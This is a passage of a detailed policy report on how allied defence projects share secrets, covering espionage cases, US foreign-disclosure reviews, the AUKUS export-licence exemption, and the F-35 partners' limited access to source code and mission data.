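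The rule was sound, but it failed because it depended on one person at one firm to report a name, and nobody at the subcontractor supervised what the employee then did. The partners tightened security procedures across the collaboration in response. Thatcher called this a continuous process and would not give Parliament the details. The joint company survived, and no government tried to take back its share of the technology.

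### The KF-21 and a partner that paid late

The KF-21 is a fighter that Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI) developed for the South Korean air force. Indonesia, the only foreign partner, agreed to pay 1.6 trillion won, about a fifth of the development cost, in return for a prototype and enough technology to assemble the jets at home. Indonesia then suspended payments for years, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Indonesia likely to buy fewer KF-21 jets*, and the two governments renegotiated repeatedly.

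In January 2024 KAI caught Indonesian staff trying to take USB drives with secret KF-21 data out of its plant at Sacheon, according to Soha's Vietnamese news report *Indonesia không nhận nguyên mẫu tiêm kích KF-21 Boramae*. A criminal inquiry followed. Press accounts from mid-2026 still describe the theft as an allegation and mention no conviction, so the case is weaker evidence than the other two.

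If the accusation is correct, the failure was in supervising visitors. The engineers were at the plant legitimately, and someone was able to copy secret files onto portable drives. KAI stopped the drives from leaving, but that does not rule out earlier copying. Fuchs and Khan took secrets to countries outside their projects, whereas Indonesia was a paying member with a right to some of KAI's data, and the dispute was partly about the limits of that right.

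In June 2025 the governments cut Indonesia's contribution to 600 billion won and narrowed its access to the technology. According to the Korean paper, Indonesia gets a prototype valued at 350 billion won, technology transfer and personnel valued at 174.2 billion, and development data valued at 75.8 billion. The total equals Indonesia's contribution.

The suspected theft was probably not the main cause. Indonesia had fallen behind on its payments long before, and in May 2024 it proposed the smaller share itself, in exchange for receiving less technology. It paid its last instalment in June 2026 and gave up local production. A South Korean analyst told Defense News that this decision looked largely practical and financial (*Indonesia drops KF-21 co-production plans, eying stock warplanes instead*, 2026). The incident may still have made Seoul less willing to offer generous terms. By September,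 though, a Korean diplomat was saying that his country remained open to developing weapons with Indonesia (Indra, *South Korea open to future defense co-development with Jakarta*, 2026).

### Leaks that needed no partner

The Joint Committee's 1951 list of four atomic spies contained three men from the British side and one American, David Greenglass. He was an Army machinist at Los Alamos who gave the Soviet Union sketches of the bomb. He had joined the Young Communist League at 16, but American vetting cleared him as readily as British vetting had cleared Fuchs.

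The list was also incomplete. Soviet telegrams released in the 1990s revealed that Theodore Hall, the youngest physicist on the Manhattan Project, was another spy at Los Alamos, as Sarah Pruitt recounts for the History channel. Counting him, two of the three best-known spies there were Americans. American officials also suspected Clarence Hiskey, a chemist, of helping a Soviet agent during the war. The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* explains that officials made no arrests partly because doing so would have drawn attention to the bomb project.

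Linwei Ding had access to Google's AI secrets as one of its software engineers, not through a joint project. He is a Chinese national who became a permanent resident of the United States in 2021. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal account on Google's cloud service. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The theft of these files, which described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models, was a different kind of loss from the theft of model weights.

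While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China to build similar systems. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* adds that, according to prosecutors, an intern used Ding's identification card to make it look as if Ding was at the office. By the time the uploads began, Ding was a permanent resident and therefore exempt from the American rule on deemed exports. Google did not adequately supervise an employee who had a legitimate reason to be on its network.

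A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that he knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September he received a sentence of one day less than 12 months for the remaining counts, and he is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). The theft is well established, but the case is much weaker evidence of espionage for a state.

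Hackers can steal secrets without an insider's help. In 2016 they broke in through an ally's supply chain, copying about 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35 and other military equipment from a small Australian subcontractor. That same year a Chinese businessman pleaded guilty in the United States to helping hackers steal data on a Boeing military transport aircraft directly from the American contractors that owned it.

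### Whether more members mean more leaks

Nobody appears to have published leak rates for projects with different numbers of members. Such a comparison would be hard to make because it could include only leaks that someone found and admitted. Hall's spying stayed out of public view for about half a century. The Dutch government left the 4-M centrifuge out of its 1980 report to parliament, and a radio programme revealed the omission only in 2005.

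The atomic spies give some support to the view that partners are riskier. British scientists were a small minority of the project's staff, so three spies among them is a high rate. But these were a few people in one wartime project, all recruited by the Soviet Union, which was then an ally and had many sympathisers in the West. Soviet intelligence also looked for physicists with wide access, and the British had sent such physicists, so the figures cannot separate the effect of being British from the effect of having that access.

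Simple arithmetic shows how adding members might affect the risk of a leak. If *n* people have full access and each has an independent chance *p* of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To take invented numbers, if 300 people have access and each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking, the chance of a leak is 26 per cent. If a new partner adds 100 equally reliable people, it rises to 33 per cent. If the partner vets badly and each of its 100 people has a one in a hundred chance of leaking, it rises to 73 per cent. If the partner's people are as reliable as the original staff and replace 100 of them, it stays at 26 per cent. The number of people with full access and the quality of the worst vetting therefore matter more than the number of member countries.

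Each new partner adds ways for secrets to leak. It brings more subcontractors, another vetting service whose work the others must take on trust, and another government that may be slow to admit a suspicion. Fuchs exploited the trust in another country's vetting, and Khan benefited from all three weaknesses. A project can reduce these risks by sharing the evidence behind clearances, making firms report foreign staff directly to the joint body, and requiring members to warn each other early of suspicions.

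Keeping partners out would close those routes too, but the project would lose their help. The Joint Committee had good reason to regret Fuchs's admission, yet it found that American scientists almost unanimously believed the bomb would have come materially later without their British and Canadian colleagues.

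## How the United States decides what allies may be told

American officials let Klaus Fuchs into the atomic project on Britain's written assurance. The United States has since signed standing agreements with dozens of countries on how each side will protect the other's secrets. These agreements make sharing possible but don't require it. American officials still decide, ally by ally and item by item, what to release. A joint project also needs its own agreement, and firms usually need export licences. Since September 2024, many firms in Britain and Australia have been exempt from some of those licences under AUKUS, their countries' security partnership with the United States.

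### What a security agreement settles

An agreement on classified information normally matches up the two governments' markings, because countries grade their secrets differently. Britain dropped its "Confidential" grade in 2014, but the United States still uses one. Many allies mark papers "Restricted", a grade the United States does not have. The two sides must settle how securely each will store the other's papers.

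They also accept each other's vetting. If British officials have cleared an engineer for secret work, the United States does not investigate her again. It likewise accepts British confirmation that a factory has a facility clearance, which means that British officials have checked its ownership, managers and arrangements for storing secrets. Many agreements let each side send security specialists to see how the other protects what it has received. This is an improvement on the unexplained assurances of 1943, although the specialists inspect the system and do not usually see the evidence about individuals.

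Visits require a separate request. A foreign engineer who wants to attend a classified meeting at an American plant applies through her government, normally some weeks ahead. The request lists her security clearance, the site, the dates and the subject. The American officials responsible for the information check whether they may disclose it to her country, and their approval limits what her hosts can discuss. For a long project, they can approve repeated visits together.

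The ban on passing information to third countries also applies between members of the same project. Britain cannot automatically pass an American drawing to the Italian team, even if Italy also has a security agreement with the United States.

An accepted security clearance does not entitle its holder to a particular secret. The holder must also need the information, and the United States must have decided that the holder's country may have it. A British engineer with the highest clearance may therefore be unable to read an American radar manual classified at a lower level. Australian employers face a similar problem. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Defence Industry Recruitment In Australia* (2026), their recruits may need both a clearance and eligibility under export-control rules, which slows hiring and reduces the number of qualified candidates who can do the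 work.

Under a 1997 agreement, NATO's 32 members protect the alliance's classified information to common standards, and each vets its own nationals, whose clearances the others accept. Separate agreements between every pair of members would number 496. But each member still decides which of its secrets to give the alliance, and NATO needs the originator's consent to pass them to outsiders. A common system makes information easier to handle once a government has shared it, but it does much less to speed up the decision to share.

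### From request to release

The Pentagon decides what allies may be told through a procedure it calls "technology release and foreign disclosure". *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes this procedure. It deals mainly with foreign military sales, in which the American government itself sells equipment to another government. These sales are not joint projects, but in both cases the government must decide which sensitive technology an ally may have.

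An ally can request a technology by formal letter or in a conversation at the American embassy. The military service that owns the technology normally assigns a foreign disclosure officer to the request. The officer looks for a policy or an earlier decision that allowed the United States to share the same or similar technology with that country. If there is one, the request goes to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency for final approval. If there isn't, the service can adopt a new policy where it has the authority, send the request to specialised reviewers, or refuse it.

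Officials told GAO that this search takes from a few days to a year. They said delays at this stage are rare, affecting fewer than one request in ten, and usually occur when the technology is new. About 7,000 sales cases go through the process each year. One official estimated that over 70 per cent continue earlier sales, such as updates to equipment the ally already has. If both figures are about right, up to 2,100 cases a year need more than a routine check. GAO did not independently validate the estimates, and the Pentagon is only now developing common measures of how long reviews take.

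Specialised reviews are divided by technology. Stealth, secure communications, night vision, satellite navigation and missile technology each have their own process. The National Disclosure Policy Committee decides whether to make exceptions to the general policy on releasing classified military information. A stealthy fighter with night-vision and satellite-navigation equipment might need three technology reviews, and possibly the committee's approval too.

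Any one of these bodies can block the request. Officials say they then often look for a version that would pass. If the only objection is to an aircraft's radio, for instance, they may offer the aircraft with a different one. This workaround can leave the ally with equipment that works less well alongside American forces.

The National Disclosure Policy Committee has ten days to review a request for an exception, but other reviews may have no deadline. The National Security Agency, which leads the review of communications equipment, has no deadline but tries to finish within ten days. No one has authority over the whole process, which officials described to GAO as "hydra-headed". A senior group meant to settle stuck cases did not do so effectively, and the Pentagon is setting up a new one.

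Secrecy also hinders the officials who run the process. A disclosure officer may lack the clearance to read reviewers' discussion of an engineering change that would make a release acceptable. The review then takes longer, and the ally hears little about why. Each military service also keeps its own database, so an army officer handling a weapon with navy components may have to ask a navy colleague which policies apply. Officials generally liked the idea of a shared system, but some worried about the security risk of putting so many sensitive policies in one place.

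Reliance on precedent favours requests for things the United States has shared before, so a joint project that develops new technology would probably have a larger share of slow cases than the arms-sale figures suggest. The Pentagon can reduce delays by writing policies for particular technologies and groups of countries before anyone asks, and by designing equipment with foreign users in mind. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained at its 2025 hearing *Department of Defense Responsibilities Related to Foreign Military Sales System* that American developers frequently ignore allies' requirements. The finished weapons then often lack approval for release to the allies that the United States plans to fight beside.

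### What speed costs

The process moved much faster after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. One official told GAO that reviews typically lasting a year were finished within weeks, and a Pentagon report to Congress in December 2024 recorded some that took only hours. Staff worked overtime and put other cases aside, so part of the speedup for Ukraine came from delaying other countries' cases.

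These cases suggest that a year-long review usually involves less than a year of actual assessment. They do not show that every review could safely take a few weeks, since the administration may have accepted risks for a country at war that it would not accept for an ordinary buyer. State Department officials told GAO that speeding up the process is potentially dangerous because it is hard to do without weakening the review. GAO gives no example of a hurried release that did harm, but such harm would be hard to undo and could take years to discover.

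The case for more staff is easier to make, because when a request waits for a busy officer, nobody is using the time to assess the risk. The navy estimated that it was 126 full-time employees short for this work. Six of the ten organisations that the Pentagon surveyed had missed review deadlines and attributed some of the delays to inadequate staffing. Some disclosure officers move to another post after six months to three years, often just as they become proficient. The Pentagon also cannot use foreign buyers' fees to fund the deliberations themselves.

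In November 2025, the Pentagon began a year-long programme of 33 reforms. It had completed 26 by May 2026, and officials said they were on track to finish the rest by November. An earlier change let individual departments decide some cases involving key allies or technologies without going to the National Disclosure Policy Committee. Officials say this saves about ten working days per case. In its own review, the Pentagon found that none of the statutes and regulations it examined impeded effective decisions, so it attributed the problem to organisation and staffing.

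Disclosure is also only one stage of an arms sale. At the Senate hearing, Keith Webster, a former Pentagon official who now works for the US Chamber of Commerce, blamed much of the delay on other stages. He said that Congress can spend months informally reviewing a contentious sale. Once the two governments have signed, the Pentagon takes another 18 months on average to award the contract for a major programme, partly because it has too few contracting staff. Webster speaks for businesses that want faster sales, so he had little reason to play down the delays that disclosure rules cause. An ally that waits years for an aircraft may have spent only a small part of that time waiting for a decision on what it could be told.

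### Joint arrangements that wait for other reasons

Joint development requires an arrangement that sets out who pays, what each partner contributes and how long the work lasts. The American military services negotiate these arrangements, and senior Pentagon offices review them. GAO's *International Agreements* (August 2026) counted 303 arrangements in the fiscal years 2021 to 2025, worth a combined $64 billion. The annual number fell from a peak of 73 in 2022 to 58 in 2025, and the annual value fell by 87 per cent over the period.

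The senior offices generally aim to finish a review within 90 days, but reviews typically take 3 to 15 months. Two memoranda that officials had marked urgent also took much longer than 90 days. The Air Force told GAO that at least 24 of its arrangements, worth more than $1.7 billion, were still waiting for approval, some since 2023.

The officials who explained this backlog to GAO mostly gave reasons other than secrecy. They identified the Pentagon's legal review as a bottleneck, because when its lawyers ask for even a minor change, the military service has to negotiate again with the foreign partner. The acquisition office, which manages the reviews, tried to get the lawyers' comments sooner, but the services said the resulting changes still lengthened the process. From 2023 to 2025, the acquisition office sent back about half of all draft memoranda and project agreements for significant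 revision.

Until 2023 the Pentagon approved joint projects in which partners paid different amounts, as long as the division was equitable. Its lawyers then began to advise that partners must pay equal shares unless the secretary of defense or a delegate approved an exception. The senior offices did not announce the change generally or update their guidance until 2026, so the services kept negotiating under the old interpretation and had to reopen several arrangements. Some partners withdrew from joint work because they could not pay an equal share, although no one had found them to be a security risk.

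Officials also cited a hiring freeze, a shortage of senior negotiators and the pandemic. In January 2025, the new administration paused certain arrangements for at least six months while it checked whether they matched its priorities.

The backlog of 24 arrangements is poor evidence that secrecy slows joint projects, because GAO does not list classification or disclosure among the reasons for the decline. Secrecy may still slow them, since officials make many disclosure decisions in a separate process whose delays would not appear in these dates.

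A delay in signing a government agreement can hold up the exchange of knowledge. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that ITAR exempts exports made under a government agreement on joint weapons work from the usual licences. If a dispute over cost shares delays the agreement, engineers may therefore have to wait for drawings that they could exchange as soon as it took effect.

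### Who can use the AUKUS exemption

Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS in September 2021. Under its first part, or "pillar", Australia will acquire nuclear-powered submarines, and under the second, the three countries will develop other advanced military technology together. A law passed for fiscal year 2024 required the president to exempt the two allies from many ITAR licence requirements once he certified that their export controls met American standards. The State Department told Congress in August 2024 that they did, and the exemption took effect on 1 September.

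The U.S. Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), the final version of the rule, sets out who may use it. American exporters must be registered with the department and eligible for licences. National government departments in Britain and Australia qualify automatically. Firms and other bodies in those two countries must enrol as "authorised users", which involves signing compliance terms and passing a review by the governments. All parties to a transfer must qualify, and the transfer must take place within the three countries.

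Under this exemption, the American firm could send the pump drawing described earlier to an enrolled British firm without a licence or a signed certificate on transfer and use. But the British firm would need some other authorisation to share the drawing with a subcontractor that had not enrolled, and the State Department's approval to send it to a partner in Italy. The same control applies to products that the British firm makes from the American data, so the exemption would reduce waiting, but much of the firm's dependence on American approval would remain.

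The exemption allows classified transfers, but the rules on classified information still apply. A related provision lets British and Australian dual nationals work with classified items if one of the three governments has cleared them to the equivalent of the American "Secret" level and they meet the other conditions.

The three countries had tried something similar before. The United States signed defence trade treaties with Britain and Australia in 2007, which came into force in 2012 and 2013. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the treaties also created approved groups of users who could trade without licences, but they covered fewer items over time because Washington moved many goods from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, where the treaties did not apply.

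| | Defence trade treaties | AUKUS exemption |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 2012 and 2013 | September 2024 |
| Structure | Separate treaties with Britain and Australia | One exemption for trade among all three countries |
| Foreign users | Approved communities in each country | Enrolled bodies, plus national government departments |
| Paperwork | Specific rules on recipients, markings and records | No special markings, but users must keep records |
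| Main gaps | Items that the treaties exclude and items now under Commerce rules | Items on the Excluded Technology List |

### What the exemption leaves out

The Excluded Technology List covers items that still need a licence or another exemption. These include most missile technology, some anti-tamper equipment, and secret anti-satellite systems. They also include technical data on submersible vessels, although submarines are the main purpose of AUKUS. One commenter on the rule warned that this restriction would disrupt both parts of the partnership. The State Department replied that it needed to keep reviewing such transfers to protect critical technologies.

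The list can restrict work that uses no American equipment. One commenter described an American company advising Australia's defence department on a secret electronic system, using only information that Australia supplies. The U.S. Department of State confirmed that the exemption does not cover classified services of this type, even if they involve no transfer of American hardware or data. It added that a service is not classified merely because the adviser reads classified papers.

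Over a three-month period, the State Department compared licence requests for Britain and Australia with the list and found that it would bar about 18 per cent of them from the exemption. The department processed those requests in 16.6 days on average, which is a short wait for a single licence. But even a few excluded items could hold up a project if all its other work depended on them. The average also leaves out the time firms spend preparing applications.

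Enrolment also takes time, up to 120 days according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Access types* (2024). A firm that needs only one drawing might get it sooner with an expedited licence, so the exemption is most useful to firms that exchange technology often. Naval Technology reported an early count of 98 approved British bodies, with another 171 applications under way. By December 2025, Britain and Australia together had more than 700 authorised users.

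These numbers measure how many can use the exemption, but not how much they use it. In Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears* (2025), the British legislator Fred Thomas summed up what companies were telling his committee, without giving figures: "There may be an approved list, but we still cannot really do anything." The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, was more positive in a survey a year after the exemption began, though it wanted further improvements.

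Some firms seem to have kept applying for licences they did not need. The Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026), a fact sheet written jointly with the Pentagon, urges companies to use exemptions where they can instead of applying for licences by default. Senior officials from both countries had exchanged letters to the same effect in February. Firms have some reason to be cautious, because a firm that relies on an exemption must decide for itself whether the transfer is lawful, a decision the government makes when a firm applies for a licence, and must take responsibility for any mistake.

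The exemption also has no effect on foreign military sales, which ITAR does not govern. A State Department official testified in 2023 that the vast majority of defence trade between the United States and Australia consists of these sales. Another told the Congressional Research Service in January 2026 that the department was not changing the process for Australia or Britain. The exemption may help engineers who work together directly, but most of the trade by value probably still goes through the slower process that GAO examined in June.

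Broader licence exemptions would not solve all of AUKUS's problems. British legislators warned in April 2026 that weak political leadership and a lack of investment in infrastructure could put the partnership at risk (Scott, 2026, *UK defence committee warns on AUKUS commitment, calls for renewed impetus*).

### Wider exemptions and the conditions attached

Critics of the list want the United States to shorten it and offer similar terms to other allies. William Greenwalt, a former Pentagon official, told the Senate hearing that the AUKUS exemption was inadequate and that close allies needed a much broader one. In *Four Defense Export Reforms for the United States*, Embree and Fein (2026) propose tiered access, with each ally's privileges depending on factors such as its export controls, clearance system and cyber defences. They write for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group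 that favours faster arms exports. They argue that missile controls mainly restrain responsible countries while China, Russia and Iran ignore them. This argument is a reason to share more with Britain and Australia, but each additional country would add to the risk of leaks.

Under their plan, the United States would set the standards and withdraw privileges from any country that stopped meeting them. Something similar has already happened to Canada, which long had its own exemption from many ITAR licences. In April 1999 the State Department removed several types of equipment from the exemption, citing unauthorised exports. Canada agreed that October to tighten its controls, and in 2001 the United States significantly expanded the exemption.

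## The F-35 and control of its software

Canada's licence exemption was a privilege that the United States had granted and could withdraw. In the programme to develop the F-35, a stealthy American fighter, Canada and seven other countries paid for their access and negotiated its terms in advance. They gained some influence over the aircraft and a chance for their firms to win work, but they did not get the source code that controls it. They therefore rely on American laboratories and networks to keep their jets up to date.

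### What the partners paid for

The programme began in 1996 as the Joint Strike Fighter, and Lockheed Martin won the main development contract in 2001. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2006) puts the eight partners' planned contributions at about $4.5 billion, or 10.9 per cent of development costs. Partners joined at one of three levels. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003) reports that those that paid more could place more staff in the programme office and had wider rights to use the project's data.

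| Level | Partners and payments | Staff in the programme office | Permitted use of project data |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Britain, $2,056 million | 10 | Any version of the F-35, in this project or later work |
| II | Italy, $1,028 million; Netherlands, $800 million | Italy 5; Netherlands 3 | Italy: the conventional and short take-off versions; Netherlands: the conventional version and the older F-16 |
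| III | Turkey, $175 million; Australia, $144 million; Norway, $122 million; Denmark, $110 million; Canada, $100 million | 1 each | Work under the development agreements only |

Britain helped set the aircraft's requirements and choose the winning design, while a level III partner had no direct vote on requirements. A partner's payment had less effect on its access to information. Partner staff at every level could read most documents in the programme's unclassified database, but some were open only to Americans. Britain paid twenty times as much as Canada, but the United States still decided what to disclose to Britain.

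The partners' share of the estimated development cost was 13.7 per cent in 2003. It later shrank because the estimate rose by about $8 billion and the agreements did not require partners to share the increase.

Other joint programmes had guaranteed each country's firms a share of the work in proportion to what the country paid, but F-35 suppliers generally had to compete. A foreign firm could not prepare a serious bid without American technical data, so it could lose the contract if the licence for that data was delayed.

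### Hundreds of licences

American officials granted more than 400 export authorisations and amendments before full development began, and the programme expected to need more than 1,000 in the next phase. Lockheed's licensing staff were so busy with urgent applications that they could forecast their workload only three months ahead.

One partner told GAO that some of its firms had been unable to bid because getting a licence would take too long, and that some American companies did not want the paperwork of involving a foreign supplier. Lockheed said it had excluded no foreign supplier from its own competitions for fear of licensing delays. Both statements may be true, because the partner's complaint was not limited to Lockheed and a company that never invites foreign bidders has no record of excluding them.

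Defense Industry Daily's *ITAR Fallout* reproduces remarks that two officials made in 2004 about delays. William Bach, a British defence minister, said that the transfer of F-35 data had fallen far behind. A senior Pentagon official, speaking of joint arms programmes in general, said that most American managers knew nothing about export controls until they heard that a missing licence was holding up the next step. On his account, managers who had not planned for the rules caused some of the delay.

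After GAO's first report, Lockheed drew up a plan showing which licences foreign suppliers would need and when. The State Department dedicated one official to the F-35, and the Pentagon also dedicated staff. Reviewers began to let applicants add missing technical detail instead of sending the application back and making the firm start again. They also handled requests for simple or widely available items separately, in two to five days. The programme office certified 350 requests from American firms to use the licence exemption for bids.

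The Global Project Authorization, a more ambitious remedy, had little success. It was a blanket approval meant to let listed firms exchange simple, unclassified technology about five days after they applied. By early 2006 the list had 46 American firms and 446 foreign ones, but only three of the American firms had used the approval. Officials said many companies preferred ordinary licences because the blanket approval required them to invest in electronic record-keeping, which was especially hard for small firms.

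Neither GAO report measures how much licensing delayed the programme. The 2006 report describes what officials did to prevent delays, and the partners would not discuss technology transfer with GAO while they were negotiating the next agreement. The figures for fast approvals also leave out preparation. Pentagon officials had started meeting applicants before they formally applied, and these consultations could take up to six months, though they usually shortened the later review.

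The F-35's best-documented delays had other causes. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* states that the estimated cost had grown by roughly $100 billion since 2002. It attributes the increase mainly to a one-year extension of development, a matching delay in production, changes in the number of aircraft bought each year, and revised labour and overhead rates. Much of the trouble came from efforts to solve weight problems in the version that lands vertically.

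Faster licensing also had risks. GAO warned in 2003 that pressure to meet the schedule could lead to inadequate reviews, and some Pentagon officials confirmed that the programme's goals had influenced decisions about what to release. By January 2006 the National Disclosure Policy Committee had granted the F-35 six exceptions to the general policy.

### Britain asks for the code

By 2006 Britain was mainly worried about what it could do with the finished aircraft. The partners were negotiating an agreement on production and later upgrades. On 14 March Paul Drayson, Britain's minister for defence procurement, told Congress that he could not sign the agreement unless Britain had the technology to upgrade, operate and maintain its jets "without recourse to others". The head of Australia's defence staff in Washington gave a similar warning, according to FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver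 technology transfer ultimatum*.

Tom Burbage, who managed the programme at Lockheed, called the issue more emotional than factual. He said that technology-transfer rules had not made it difficult for any partner's company to do its assigned work, though he admitted that licensing was "cumbersome". But he was talking about building the aircraft, while Drayson was asking about the decades after delivery. Burbage also pointed out that Britain would receive no jets until 2014 and that the United States does not release technology so far ahead of delivery. Britain therefore had to decide whether to commit itself based on a promise that the technology would be released later.

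In May, President George W. Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, announced that Britain would have "the ability to successfully operate, upgrade, employ, and maintain" the aircraft and would keep "operational sovereignty" over it. Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* recounts that officials signed a statement of principles in July and planned to add classified annexes on particular technologies. On 12 December Drayson signed the memorandum on production and said he had received the necessary assurances. Flight International reported that operational sovereignty included the ability to modify the aircraft to meet national requirements.

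In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the F-35 programme's international affairs, told Reuters that no other country would get the aircraft's source code. "That includes everybody," he said in the interview, which the Congressional Research Service reprints. The United States would set up a facility, probably in Florida, to change the software and send new versions to all users. Schreiber said that nobody was completely happy with this arrangement but that it met every partner's requirements. Britain's defence ministry replied that it had the data it needed at that stage and was confident of receiving the rest.

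The public assurances do not show that the United States went back on its word. They promise that Britain will be able to do certain things with the aircraft but do not mention source code, and the annexes are secret. They therefore do not support the account in *U.S. Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* (Moore, Young and colleagues, 2010), a presentation from Cranfield University in England, that Britain got access to the code in 2006 and that Washington reopened the matter three years later. Britain did not get what Drayson had asked for in March 2006, since it would need an American facility to change the software. But American officials could reasonably say that they had kept to the wording of the May statement.

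The dispute seems to have delayed the project only slightly. The American government had hoped to conclude the production agreement by December 2006, and Britain signed that month. The effect on trust may have been greater. Moore and colleagues accept that the United States has every reason to protect its most advanced technology, but argue that allies who see how it treats Britain will be less willing to join American-led projects.

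### Source code, mission data and the logistics system

In 2009, the F-35 had about eight million lines of software on board. The source code controls how the aircraft flies and uses its radar and weapons. An engineer with access to it can find out why the radar misses a certain target, correct the fault, or connect a new missile. Partners' aircraft run the finished program, but the partners cannot inspect or rewrite its source code. According to *Access denied?* (Hunt, 2025), even BAE Systems, the British firm that builds part of the aircraft, knows how its own equipment connects to the aircraft but not what happens beyond that connection.

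A partner that wants to add a weapon must therefore wait for Lockheed and the programme office. Britain plans to arm its jets with the European Meteor missile, but in 2025 it did not expect to do so before the early 2030s, partly because a major American software upgrade was running late. The upgrade's technical problems had nothing to do with secrecy, but Britain could not avoid the wait by doing the work itself because it did not have the code.

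Mission data files are separate from the source code. They help the aircraft distinguish friend from foe, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* explains. A file might describe the signal of a particular air-defence radar, for example. If an adversary introduces a radar that is not in the file, the jet may pick up its signal without recognising the threat. A partner can update the file to change what its aircraft recognises without changing the program.

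Partners prepare these files in American laboratories. *F-35 PSC*, a page by the responsible US Air Force unit, the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, says that the countries the wing supports pay the whole cost. American policy nevertheless forbids them to test independently outside the continental United States, and security rules reserve certain tasks for American citizens. The laboratories run each file on real F-35 equipment, so moving the laboratories abroad would mean sending that equipment and the means to study how it responds to different radars.

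Britain and Australia have 60 military staff in the laboratory they share with Canada, alongside 30 Americans. In the Norwegian and Italian laboratory, 15 staff from the two countries work with 35 Americans. A third laboratory serves all the other countries and has 40 American staff.

Partners have gained some ability to create mission data through the arrangement. They had none of their own when the complex opened in 2016, according to Air Force Reserve Command. Italy has since completed a file on its own, though still inside the American complex, according to Aronson's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF*. In May 2026 the 337th Electronic Warfare Squadron took over the work at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, according to *350 SWW activates 337 EWS, Inactivates F-35 PSC* (2026), a notice from DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service.

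Defense-Aerospace's *US Software Stranglehold Threatens F-35 Foreign Operations* criticises the wait for updated threat data. A foreign operator that detects a new radar in Estonia or Syria must send the data to the United States, wait in a queue and receive an updated file before its F-35s can identify the signal. The queue would matter most in a war, when many countries might want urgent updates at the same time.

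The logistics system, which manages maintenance and spare parts, was originally the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), and the United States is replacing it with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone* (Trevithick, 2026) explains that the same network delivers software updates, loads mission data before a flight and collects intelligence afterwards. A partner that lost access would therefore lose these functions as well as support for maintenance and spare parts. Some countries, including the Netherlands, have isolated parts of their reprogramming work because they feared that the network would expose sensitive national information.

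Israel obtained more freedom than any of the eight partners, although it contributed only about $50 million, a fortieth of Britain's payment. Trevithick describes it as the only country known to have won the right to install its own software. Israel could do this without the source code, since a country can add programs through an agreed connection without reading the software underneath, much as a phone owner installs an app. The 2009 refusal applied to Israel too. Israel can also operate its jets outside the logistics network and carry out the heaviest maintenance itself. Its independence has limits, though, since it still appears on the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's list of countries that fund and use the mission-data laboratories.

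### The case for one code base

There are sound technical reasons for keeping a single version of the code. When the same software handles flying, sensors and weapons, a change to one part can cause a fault in another. If nine governments each changed the code, engineers would have to test nine versions for safety and make every later upgrade work with all of them. The aircraft might also stop exchanging data reliably in a joint operation. Lockheed argued in 2009 that upgrading every country's jets together kept them up to date affordably.

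Secrecy also matters, because wider access would make a leak more likely. Hunt points out that Russia and China would very much like a copy of the aircraft's systems, which would reveal its strengths and weaknesses. There is also a commercial motive, since Defense Industry Daily mentions American concern that others might use the code to develop their own products.

Even the Pentagon and Lockheed have disagreed over who owns the software. Host (2019) reports that a dispute over rights to nine algorithms delayed work on the Pentagon's own F-35 simulator, which it needed before it could decide on full-rate production. This dispute was between a company and its own government, so the delay did not result from keeping secrets from allies.

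Safety and compatibility require one body to approve every change to the software, but that body could be a joint office, and partners' engineers could read the code in a secure room without being allowed to alter it. The stronger arguments for withholding the code altogether are that it might be leaked or copied commercially, and that the United States paid nearly nine-tenths of the development cost.

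### Turkey's removal

In July 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the programme because it had bought the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. Hunt explains that Washington feared F-35s flying every day near the system's radars would let Russia build a detailed picture of the aircraft. Russia could have learned this from the radar records alone, without a spy like Fuchs or Khan.

Turkey had joined the development work as a level III partner and planned to buy 100 jets. The United States kept the first jets built for Turkey. Ellen Lord, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that Turkish industry would lose more than $9 billion in expected work over the life of the programme. Removing Turkey also cost the other members money, because Turkish firms made more than 900 F-35 parts. Lord put the American cost of moving that work to other suppliers at $500–600 million. The Pentagon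 continued to accept Turkish parts during the changeover, which limited the disruption to production.

These figures measure the cost of excluding a partner after it has become a supplier, but they do not show that the decision was wrong. If Russia had learned to track the F-35 reliably, the loss to every country that flies it could have been far greater, though nobody outside the governments concerned can judge how likely that was.

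### The "kill switch"

Turkey lost its F-35s before it could bring them home, but in 2025 other governments began to ask what the United States could do to jets they already had. That March, after President Donald Trump paused military aid to Ukraine, European news reports raised the possibility of a hidden "kill switch" that could disable exported F-35s. The rumours remain unsubstantiated, and the F-35 programme office replied, "There is no kill switch." Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* also reports that Canada and Portugal were reconsidering which fighters to buy.

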